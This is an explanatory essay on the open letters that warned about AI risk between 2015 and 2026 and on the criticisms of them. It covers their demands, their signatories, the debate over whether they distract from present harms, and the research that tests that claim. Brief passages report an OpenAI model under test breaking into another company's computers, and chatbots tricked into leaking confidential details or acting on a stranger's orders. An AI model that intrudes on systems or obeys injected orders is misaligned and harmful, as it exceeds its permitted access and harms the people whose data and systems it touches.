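# Criticisms of open letters that call for caution on artificial intelligence

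## The open letters and what each one asked for

Since 2015, scientists, company executives and other public figures have signed a series of open letters about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The letters' force comes partly from the names signed under them. The earliest politely requests more research, several later ones call for a pause or a ban, and the latest accuses a single company of recklessness. Two nonprofits organised most of the letters: the Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco.

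Signatures lend a letter authority. A newspaper reader cannot check a claim about machine learning but may well trust Stephen Hawking. Signatures also show the signers who else shares their concern. Organisers describe this with a term from game theory, common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. If many researchers worry about AI but none of them mentions it for fear of sounding foolish, each will conclude that few others worry. A public list of names corrects that mistake. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives more or less this reason for collecting signatures. FLI also used the phrase "common knowledge" in 2025, as did John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, when he explained why he had signed a letter in 2026.

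All this depends on the names being real. The Future of Life Institute confirms signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review the rest. It also contacts some signers directly or finds a public declaration from them. These checks have failed at least once, in March 2023, when somebody leaked a letter before its launch and pranksters or enemies added false names. The Future of Life Institute (2023) later said that it had improved its process.

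### Seven letters, 2015 to 2026

The first letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. It recommends more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial", by which it means that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A longer list of research questions accompanied it. The letter mentions "pitfalls" and says AI might help to end disease and poverty, but it does not mention extinction or ask anyone to stop anything. FLI announced it on 11 January 2015, according to the date on *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), and has since counted 11,251 signatures. Most of the field's leading figures signed. The signers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, as well as the founders of the company DeepMind, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk,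 and Jen-Hsun Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later a prominent sceptic about the danger, also signed, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the danger is close to certain.

Six months later, on 28 July 2015, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at a conference in Buenos Aires. It concerns weapons that pick and attack targets with no human involved, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who fit a description. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones. The signers expected such weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades" and called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Conversation reported this as an appeal to the United Nations, though the letter does not specify who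 should enact the ban. Musk and Hawking signed again, along with the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the linguist Noam Chomsky.

When Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for such a ban, reprinted this letter, it had 20,171 signatories, of whom 2,981, or about one in seven, were researchers in AI or robotics. FLI's page now shows 34,378 signatories.

The best-known letter followed in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Pause Letter for short, asks all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter says the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories do not pause quickly. During the pause, developers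 and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers add that they do not want to halt AI development in general.

Much of the later dispute concerns other parts of the letter, which runs to several hundred words. It presents its reasons as a series of questions, starting with propaganda and lost jobs and ending with nonhuman minds that might replace us and the loss of control of civilisation. The footnote for its claim of "profound risks" cites both a well-known paper on the harms of language models and a book about superintelligence, though writers in these two fields seldom agree. The letter also asks policymakers for measures that would outlast any pause: new regulators, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It doesn't specify how to measure power in its central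 phrase, "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI later suggested using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as a stand-in.

The letter is dated 22 March, but the press reported on it on the 29th. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signers that day, including Musk, Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Bengio and Russell also signed. The count has since reached 31,810, and FLI conceded early on that not all signers agreed with every word.

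Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the Extinction Statement, a single sentence of 22 words. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It has no addressee or deadline and proposes no measure. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a letter because more people could agree to it, and hundreds signed. CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also notes that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. The release's headline puts the risk "on scale with nuclear war", which goes slightly further than the statement, since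 a signer could agree that both dangers deserve priority and still think one is much smaller than the other.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". The statement defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while FLI's launch release uses a looser definition, with "most" in place of "essentially all". Although the statement uses the word "prohibition", Russell denied that it was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers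 and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) sought signatories for this statement well beyond computer science. They include Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, but also Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, evangelical leaders, and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reports that, despite its title, almost 65,000 people had signed within the month. The statement's site has since shown 71,390 names, including 5,000 carried over from another group's petition, while FLI's general list of its letters gives 134,015.

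Only employees of leading AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter of 28 July 2026. It warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. The signatories write that companies believe they could be close to this, that it might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and each country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the ability to slow down if it becomes necessary, but do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

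Amodei also signed this letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape it, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Týden.cz's *Hrozba samoreplikace* (2026), citing agency copy, reported that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it. It also reported that the letter came just after an OpenAI model being tested had got into another AI company's computers.

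The number of signatures rose from 1,171 on an early version of the site to 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) noted it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduced a rough tally from the first evening that compared signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google and its DeepMind division. Senior staff signed at a much higher rate than the rest.

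Less than four months later, on 18 November 2026, CAIS released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which targeted Anthropic itself. The company's shares began trading the next day. The signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". CAIS was more specific in its announcement. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, it said that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as an advantage, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause on its own, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. On lobbying, the signers endorsed only the charge that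 Anthropic sought rules that suited it, which a company can do without weakening a safety bill.

About 430 people had signed by the next evening (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*), and more than 1,000 by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The signatories are an unusual mix. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, and Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

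### What kind of text each letter is

The seven texts fall into six kinds, but people, especially critics, tend to speak of "the AI letters" as though they all made the same argument.

| Letter | Date | Organiser | What it does | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter | January 2015 | FLI | Sets a research agenda | 11,251 |
| Autonomous weapons letter | July 2015 | FLI, with AI researchers | Demands an action: a ban on a class of weapons | 34,378 |
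| Pause Letter | March 2023 | FLI | Demands an action: a halt of six months or more | 31,810 |
| Extinction Statement | May 2023 | CAIS | States a priority | Hundreds |
| Superintelligence Statement | October 2025 | FLI | Demands a ban with conditions for lifting it | 71,390 or 134,015 |
| Pacing the Frontier letter | July 2026 | AI company employees, with two nonprofits | Asks for the means to slow down later | 1,324 |
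| MisAnthropic Statement | November 2026 | CAIS | Accuses one company | Over 1,000 |

The letters made different kinds of request, so an objection that is fatal to one may not apply to another. The objection that nobody could enforce a pause is a serious one for the Pause Letter, whose signers wanted a halt that outsiders could verify and that included every key actor. It does not apply to the Extinction Statement, because someone can think pauses hopeless and still rank the risk of extinction with pandemics, perhaps hoping that research will deal with it. The employees behind the Pacing the Frontier letter state that the world lacks the tools to pace development deliberately, which is why they want somebody to build them. A critic who says that a slowdown is unenforceable today therefore agrees with them. To disagree, the critic would have to argue that such tools can never work or that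 having them would be dangerous.

If superintelligence is a fantasy, much of the alarm in the Pause Letter is unfounded, but the case made in the weapons letter is unaffected, because a quadcopter that hunts people needs no superhuman mind. The ban that the Superintelligence Statement calls for would be pointless, but it would do little damage unless officials defined superintelligence so loosely that the ban covered ordinary AI. A sceptic who wants to call the ban harmful as well as pointless therefore needs a second argument about how governments would write and apply it.

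The MisAnthropic Statement differs from the other letters because its main charges concern one company's conduct. One charge is that in February 2026 Anthropic gave up a commitment to pause. Readers can check this against the company's published policies without having any opinion about extinction, which helps explain how people who want AI faster and people who want it stopped could both sign the statement.

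### Who the critics are, and what they can hit

Most of the criticism comes from four groups. Researchers who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination, exploited labour, fraud and errors that people rely on, object that the letters dwell on a speculative future. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru is among the best known of these researchers. Sceptics about AI's powers think the letters overstate what the technology can do now or will soon be able to do, and they point to earlier forecasts, such as those about self-driving cars, that mostly failed to come true on time. Opponents of regulation expect controls to do more harm than the danger they guard against, and thezvi relates that some of them responded even to the modest Pacing the Frontier letter with cries of "international tyranny". The fourth group fears AI more than the letters do. One member, Nate Soares, president of the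 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through that same letter clause by clause and found it "still softpedaling".

People with these different positions have sometimes signed the same letter. Émile Torres, a philosopher who attacked the Extinction Statement, signed the MisAnthropic Statement, as did Soares and Verdon. Soares had also signed the research letter in 2015.

A criticism of an open letter can have four targets. The first is the letter's factual claims, such as the Pause Letter's claim that laboratories are in an "out-of-control race". The second is its demand, since six months may be too short to be useful or too long to be tolerable, whatever the facts about the race. The third is the authority of the signers, which a critic can question by asking what they know about the subject and what they stand to gain. The fourth is the letter's value as a tactic. A critic can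 accept the claims, the demand and the signers' authority but still object to the tactic, for example because it frightens the wrong people or uses up attention that a better proposal needed. The Extinction Statement proposes no specific measure, so its ranking of priorities is the closest thing it has to a demand.

A criticism counts only against what it addresses, and much of the debate overlooks this. Suppose a critic shows that the head of an AI company profits when the public believes AI is immensely powerful. That is a good reason to give his signature less weight, and readers who relied on it should return to their earlier view. But his profit is not evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction, which depends on what the systems can do and how people build and use them. Defenders make the same kind of mistake when they answer a doubt about the six-month pause by pointing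 to the Turing Award winners who signed the letter calling for it.

A letter's demand usually rests on factual claims, so a critic who refutes the claims often undermines the demand as well. Refuting the demand does much less to weaken the claims. If a six-month pause turned out to be unworkable, the danger the signers described would be just as large and would still need some other response.

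## Do the letters draw attention away from present harms?

In 2023 the most common complaint about the Pause Letter and the Extinction Statement was that the signers were worrying about the wrong things. Critics said that AI systems already discriminate, mislead people and depend on badly paid labour, and that hundreds of experts had chosen to talk about the end of civilisation instead. Few of these critics were allied with the industry, and many had spent years documenting how AI systems harm people.

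Two days after the Pause Letter reached the press, Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute, the linguist Emily Bender, her University of Washington colleague Angelina McMillan-Major, and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, published a reply. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023) complained that the letter dealt with "none of the ongoing harms" of AI and listed three: companies exploit workers and take people's data on a massive scale, to the profit of a handful of firms; synthetic text and images are multiplying, which reproduces old forms of oppression and makes reliable information harder to find; and power is becoming concentrated in a few hands, which deepens inequality. They partly blamed longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in what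 we do now.

Their demands apply regardless of how powerful the next model is. They wanted regulation that forces companies to be open. People should always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and companies should document and disclose their training data and model designs. Companies should also be responsible for what their products produce, and they argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" undermines this by making the machine seem responsible instead. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as migrants who face automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers traumatised by filtering a model's output.

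Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went through the Pause Letter's questions in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed with the signers that misinformation, work and safety are three of the main risks, but objected that in each case the signers had picked a speculative version of the problem over one that was already hurting people.

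The signers feared a flood of machine-made propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that spreading a falsehood is much harder than writing one, and that freely available language models had existed for some time without any prominent use for misinformation. They were more worried about people who trust a chatbot because it sounds plausible. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. The signers also asked whether we should automate away all the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to artists whose pictures companies had used without payment, and to the workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour. The signers feared losing control of civilisation, while users had already got nearly every chatbot on the market to reveal confidential details. A hacked personal assistant could leak private data,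 shut down systems or spread a worm across the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended treating all these risks as matters of product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for a search engine and a medical tool.

Some of these pairs do not set a future harm against a present one. Propaganda written by a language model was a near-term worry in 2023, and Narayanan and Kapoor objected that there was little evidence for it. The two versions of the safety risk overlap, since an assistant that takes harmful actions on a stranger's orders is a small instance of the loss of control that the signers feared, and better security would help with both.

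The post's stronger charge is that worries about extinction had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from pressing risks. In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute, made a similar charge against the Extinction Statement. They accused AI companies of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios while facial recognition led to wrongful arrests, people made deepfake pornography, and management software denied workers wages they had earned.

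Critics often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that the letters leave out present harms, which anyone can check by reading them. The second is that warnings about the future make people, newsrooms or governments do less about present harms, which is a claim about cause and effect. The third is that present harms deserve priority, which evidence alone cannot decide because it depends partly on what we think we owe to whom.

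### What the letters leave out

The Pause Letter covers present harms unevenly, but Gebru and her co-authors go too far in saying that it addresses "none" of them. The signers raise concerns about propaganda and jobs. They call for watermarks, liability, outside audits and a certification system, and they want developers to make "today's" systems more accurate, transparent and trustworthy. Gebru and her co-authors said they agreed with a number of the recommendations, and the one they named, watermarking, would help with synthetic media, which is on their own list of harms.

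The critics were right about much of the rest. The letter doesn't mention discrimination, the people who label and filter data, or artists' unpaid work. It touches only briefly on the concentration of power, where the signers write that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Gebru and her colleagues agreed, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money should not make these decisions either. The letter's main demand, a pause on training new models, also does nothing for people already harmed by existing systems, because those systems would keep running.

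The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) on the same day as the four researchers' statement. Its staff called discrimination, misinformation, economic concentration and damage to workers and the environment "deeply concerning", and wrote that these and the larger dangers "are not mutually exclusive challenges". They pointed out that FLI had backed the European Union's AI Act and the US Federal Trade Commission's action against misleading claims about AI. This is good evidence of what the organisation cares about, but the letter that tens of thousands of people signed doesn't mention discrimination.

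The Extinction Statement mentions no present harms, though its preamble acknowledges that AI poses other serious risks. This omission is a weak objection to a 22-word text about one danger, just as a petition for better flood defences need not mention house fires. The criticism has force only if the letters actually drew attention or money away from work on present harms.

### Do warnings about extinction make people care less?

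Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this question on members of the public in three online experiments, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 participants in all through the survey site Prolific, balanced the samples by sex and political ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

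Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. The control group read nothing, and the other three each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to human existence, another's dealt with immediate harms, and the third's dealt with benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

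Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In the first study, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons to rate separately the likelihood of each outcome within ten years and its impact if it happened. In June they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

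If warnings about extinction distract people from immediate harms, those who have just read such warnings should rate these harms lower. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines in points on the rating scale. The last column shows the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
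|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
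| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

As expected, the extinction headlines strengthened beliefs about existential harm. Most of their effects on beliefs about immediate harm were small, positive and easily explained by chance, but two stand out. In the first study, the headlines made participants rate AI as more capable of immediate harm, by 0.18 points, which is the opposite of distraction. In the second, they lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points. This drop narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and it is the only sign of distraction in the table. It did not recur in the third study, which was larger, and the rise in perceived capability was weaker there. Participants in that study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

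So readers who learn about the risk of extinction do not usually stop caring about bias. Some defenders of the letters have overstated this finding. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich's news service that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

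The participants read five headlines once and answered questions about them, whereas the critics were complaining about months of coverage and its effect on institutions. A rating scale also lets people give high marks to everything, while newspapers, foundations and legislative committees have to choose how to use limited space, money and hearing time. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings, which are closer to a real choice, in their first two studies, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, similarly concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

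Extinction warnings may not hold much of the public's attention in the first place. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy groups, argue that such warnings have not mobilised people for long, and that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern.

### Newsrooms, laboratories and legislatures

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to test the argument at this level. It was written by seven academics, one of whom, Risto Uuk, works for FLI. They break the argument into steps. Talk of extinction supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future too. These effects then supposedly draw attention away from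 present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for any of these steps. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. They accepted that some distraction was possible.

The evidence that the letters don't draw attention away from present harms consists largely of examples. If a governor signs a bill against deepfakes while experts warn of extinction, that shows politicians can attend to both, but he might have signed three such bills if nobody had mentioned extinction. To find out, we need counts, ideally from before and after the letters.

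Attention is easiest to measure in news coverage. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found 16,312 that described a harm or risk from AI. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent of these, societal risks, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, in 50.6 per cent, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 per cent. Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 per cent, nearly twice as often as existential risk, but environmental damage appeared in only 1.86 per cent. The researchers used a language model to sort the articles, and its categories often differed from those chosen by human coders, so small differences between these percentages mean little.

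These figures make it unlikely that extinction dominated the news. But they combine almost three years of coverage, so they cannot show whether stories about discrimination declined in the spring of 2023. The tone of coverage did change. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that warning language became up to three times as common after ChatGPT's release, and that writers referred more often to "AI risks" without specifying which. Readers can take a vague warning to be about anything, so such warnings may not draw attention to present harms even when they do not displace coverage of them.

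The critics' best evidence comes from research on AI. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety, which Silva defined as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, rose from 0.5 per cent of the total to 6.4 per cent. Their share rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, just after the letters. Papers on AI ethics, which covers discrimination, privacy and similar harms, stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. But at the mainstream technical conferences, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 per cent by 2025, when safety papers had reached 6.4 per cent.

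Ethics research lost ground only relative to safety research. The number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 a year, while the conferences almost tripled in size. Most of the growth in safety research was not about extinction. Nearly three quarters of the 2,182 safety papers dealt with how models work inside, how to attack them to find weaknesses, or how to train them to behave, and only 28 were about scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Companies that sell chatbots have commercial reasons to want well-behaved models, which would explain much of the growth even without the letters.

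The small overlap between AI safety research and the older field of AI ethics is more troubling for the signers. Silva found that 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers, and that no safety paper named Black communities. Some of this gap follows from the classification, which counts most work on social bias as ethics, but Silva also checked safety papers for any mention of race and found eight. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, traced co-authorship across 6,442 papers and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stay within one field. People who study discrimination will therefore benefit little if a funder or a conference moves towards safety.

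Only scattered funding figures are available, and they show no decline in money for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023, after both letters, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Its grants to Gebru's institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Some of this money may be a response to the letters, from funders who wanted to restore the balance. But nobody has published a full comparison of what each field received before and after 2023.

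Legislators and officials have left a longer paper trail. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. Their counts do not sort neatly into future and present:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of these, documents that treat it in detail |
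|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in AI systems' security | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

Discrimination gets more than twice as many mentions as AI with goals of its own, which is the danger most people have in mind when they talk about extinction. Two of the harms on Gebru and her colleagues' list, the treatment of workers and the concentration of power, get very few mentions. AI with goals of its own is unlikely to have drawn attention away from them, since it gets so few mentions itself. Hung and colleagues suggest that legislators avoid these subjects because it is hard to agree on who gets what. Dangerous capabilities, which appear in 123 documents, are more likely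 to have been the distraction the critics feared, though a model that helps with a cyberattack is no longer a speculative danger.

A language model made the counts, and the MIT researchers who built the classification found that it too often classified documents as covering a risk. The counts also leave out general laws on employment, civil rights and competition, which already provide a good deal of protection against present harms. At least in Britain, some legislators agreed with the complaint. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee concluded that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

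These counts are coarse, so crowding out may still have happened without showing up in them. But the critics stated it as fact in 2023, and three years later the best evidence for it is a falling share of papers at some technical conferences.

### Which harms should come first

Even if the letters drew no attention away from other problems, a critic could still say that the signers had their priorities wrong. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued this in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, on the day the Extinction Statement appeared. They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They doubted that extinction by AI was as pressing as the ongoing pandemic, the imminent threat of nuclear war created by the war in Ukraine, or climate change, which had very likely begun to do catastrophic damage.

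Lazar and colleagues then presented the signers with a dilemma. If the signers think that today's systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If they don't think so, the danger depends on a scientific advance that nobody can predict, and other AI risks are more urgent. Lazar and colleagues believed that most signers held the second view. They added that people will be able to do great harm with AI long before AI could do it alone, and that a society that will not deal with the AI risks it already has gives little reason for confidence that it will deal with later ones.

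The dilemma depends on an ambiguity in "urgent". A danger can be years away and still require work now, as when a dam is expected to fail in ten years and the repair takes nine. A signer who thinks that learning to control advanced AI is similarly slow work could want it to start now without believing that catastrophe is imminent. The estimate that runaway AI was "a way off yet" also looks dated. By July 2026, employees of the leading companies had written in the Pacing the Frontier letter that their employers believed recursive self-improvement could be close. The point about practice holds up better because it doesn't rely on a forecast. Regulators who cannot deal with a biased hiring program are unlikely to manage something harder, whenever it comes.

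In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors argued that doomsday talk spurs nations to compete over AI and lets executives dominate the debate, a passage reprinted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who signed the Pause Letter, replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He defended the signers' priorities with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. As a rough guide he used commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. He argued that a technology that might kill everyone should be at least that safe, so anyone who wants to set the danger aside must be extremely sure of being right. Price also wanted the same community to work on short-term and long-term risks together.

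We can use his rule to decide whether to dismiss a danger, but not how to rank it against others. The rule is a good answer to Hanna and Bender, who call the danger imaginary, but it hardly addresses the view of Lazar and colleagues, who would keep extreme risks in the conversation without letting them dominate it.

How people rank the dangers depends on how they count them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to eight million deaths, so someone who counts expected deaths will put extinction near the top even at low odds. Someone who thinks a government's first duty is to people it is already failing can accept that arithmetic and still rank present harms higher. Silva goes further and asks who decides what counts as a catastrophe. Racism against Black people has had catastrophic effects for centuries, yet researchers classify the harm that AI does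 to them as "bias". Silva quotes Max Tegmark of FLI, who in 2023 answered a question about present dangers by saying that once we are extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". His answer gives extinction priority, which is in tension with his institute's assurance that the two concerns do not compete.

Much of this disagreement is about how likely extinction is, however, and people who disagree about that will keep disagreeing about priorities even if they share the same values. Few critics would dismiss a one-in-ten chance of extinction within their children's lifetimes, and most signers would give up little to avert a one-in-a-billion chance.

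### Can the same rules serve both?

Defenders often reply that audits, liability and transparency help with both kinds of harm, so nobody has to choose between them. This reply has some merit. The Pause Letter's signers asked for watermarks, audits and liability, while Gebru and her co-authors asked for labels on synthetic media, disclosure, and for builders to be accountable for their products. The harms may also be connected. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that the political and social damage AI does today can make other threats to humanity worse. The Pause Letter cites their paper in its first footnote. But Swoboda and colleagues concede that some measures help with only one concern. For instance, cleaning biased material out of training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

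President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the Extinction Statement, suggests that concern about extinction did not lead policymakers to neglect other harms. The October 2023 order had legal force, though Congress never voted on it, and it covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of extinction shifts money and legislators' attention, praised it as comprehensive.

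Fewer of the measures in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI served both concerns than the defenders' reply suggests. Guidance on labelling synthetic content did. But the order also made companies report safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and those tests covered matters such as weapons, cyberattacks and escape from human control. They would not have helped a tenant whom a screening program had wrongly rejected. Separate guidance on discrimination addressed the tenant's problem, but it had no bearing on runaway AI. The order did not create new liability for harm, which both sides wanted. It therefore addressed the two concerns mostly through separate measures. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, so both sides lost the measures they had gained.

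California has treated present harms and catastrophic risks more separately. Swoboda and colleagues report that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Gebru and her colleagues had asked for this kind of disclosure, but the law does not count discrimination as a catastrophic risk. Most of the companies' own safety frameworks also omit discrimination. Silva reports that they specify when a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks requires action, but that most set no such threshold for a model that treats racial groups differently. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions, which shows that companies can include one, and a signer who fears extinction has no reason to oppose it.

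## Do the letters exaggerate what AI can do?

Gebru and her colleagues also complained that the Pause Letter credits AI with powers it does not have. This objection is more basic than a disagreement over priorities, because if machines will never have the abilities a danger depends on, that danger needs no attention at all. Critics made the same charge in the year of the first letters, long before ChatGPT.

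### The Luddite Award

In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, published a list of the year's ten worst "innovation killers" and asked the public to pick a winner. ITIF (2015) called the prize the Luddite Award, after Ned Ludd, remembered as the leader of English workers who smashed mechanised looms. The list included Wyoming for outlawing citizen science and Ohio for banning red-light cameras. Two entries concerned AI, one for "alarmists" who touted an AI apocalypse and one for campaigners for a ban on killer robots. ITIF (2016) announced in January that the alarmists, Elon Musk among them, had won with 27 per cent of the vote. According to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, the previous year's main prize had gone to the states that stopped Musk's company Tesla from selling cars directly to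 customers.

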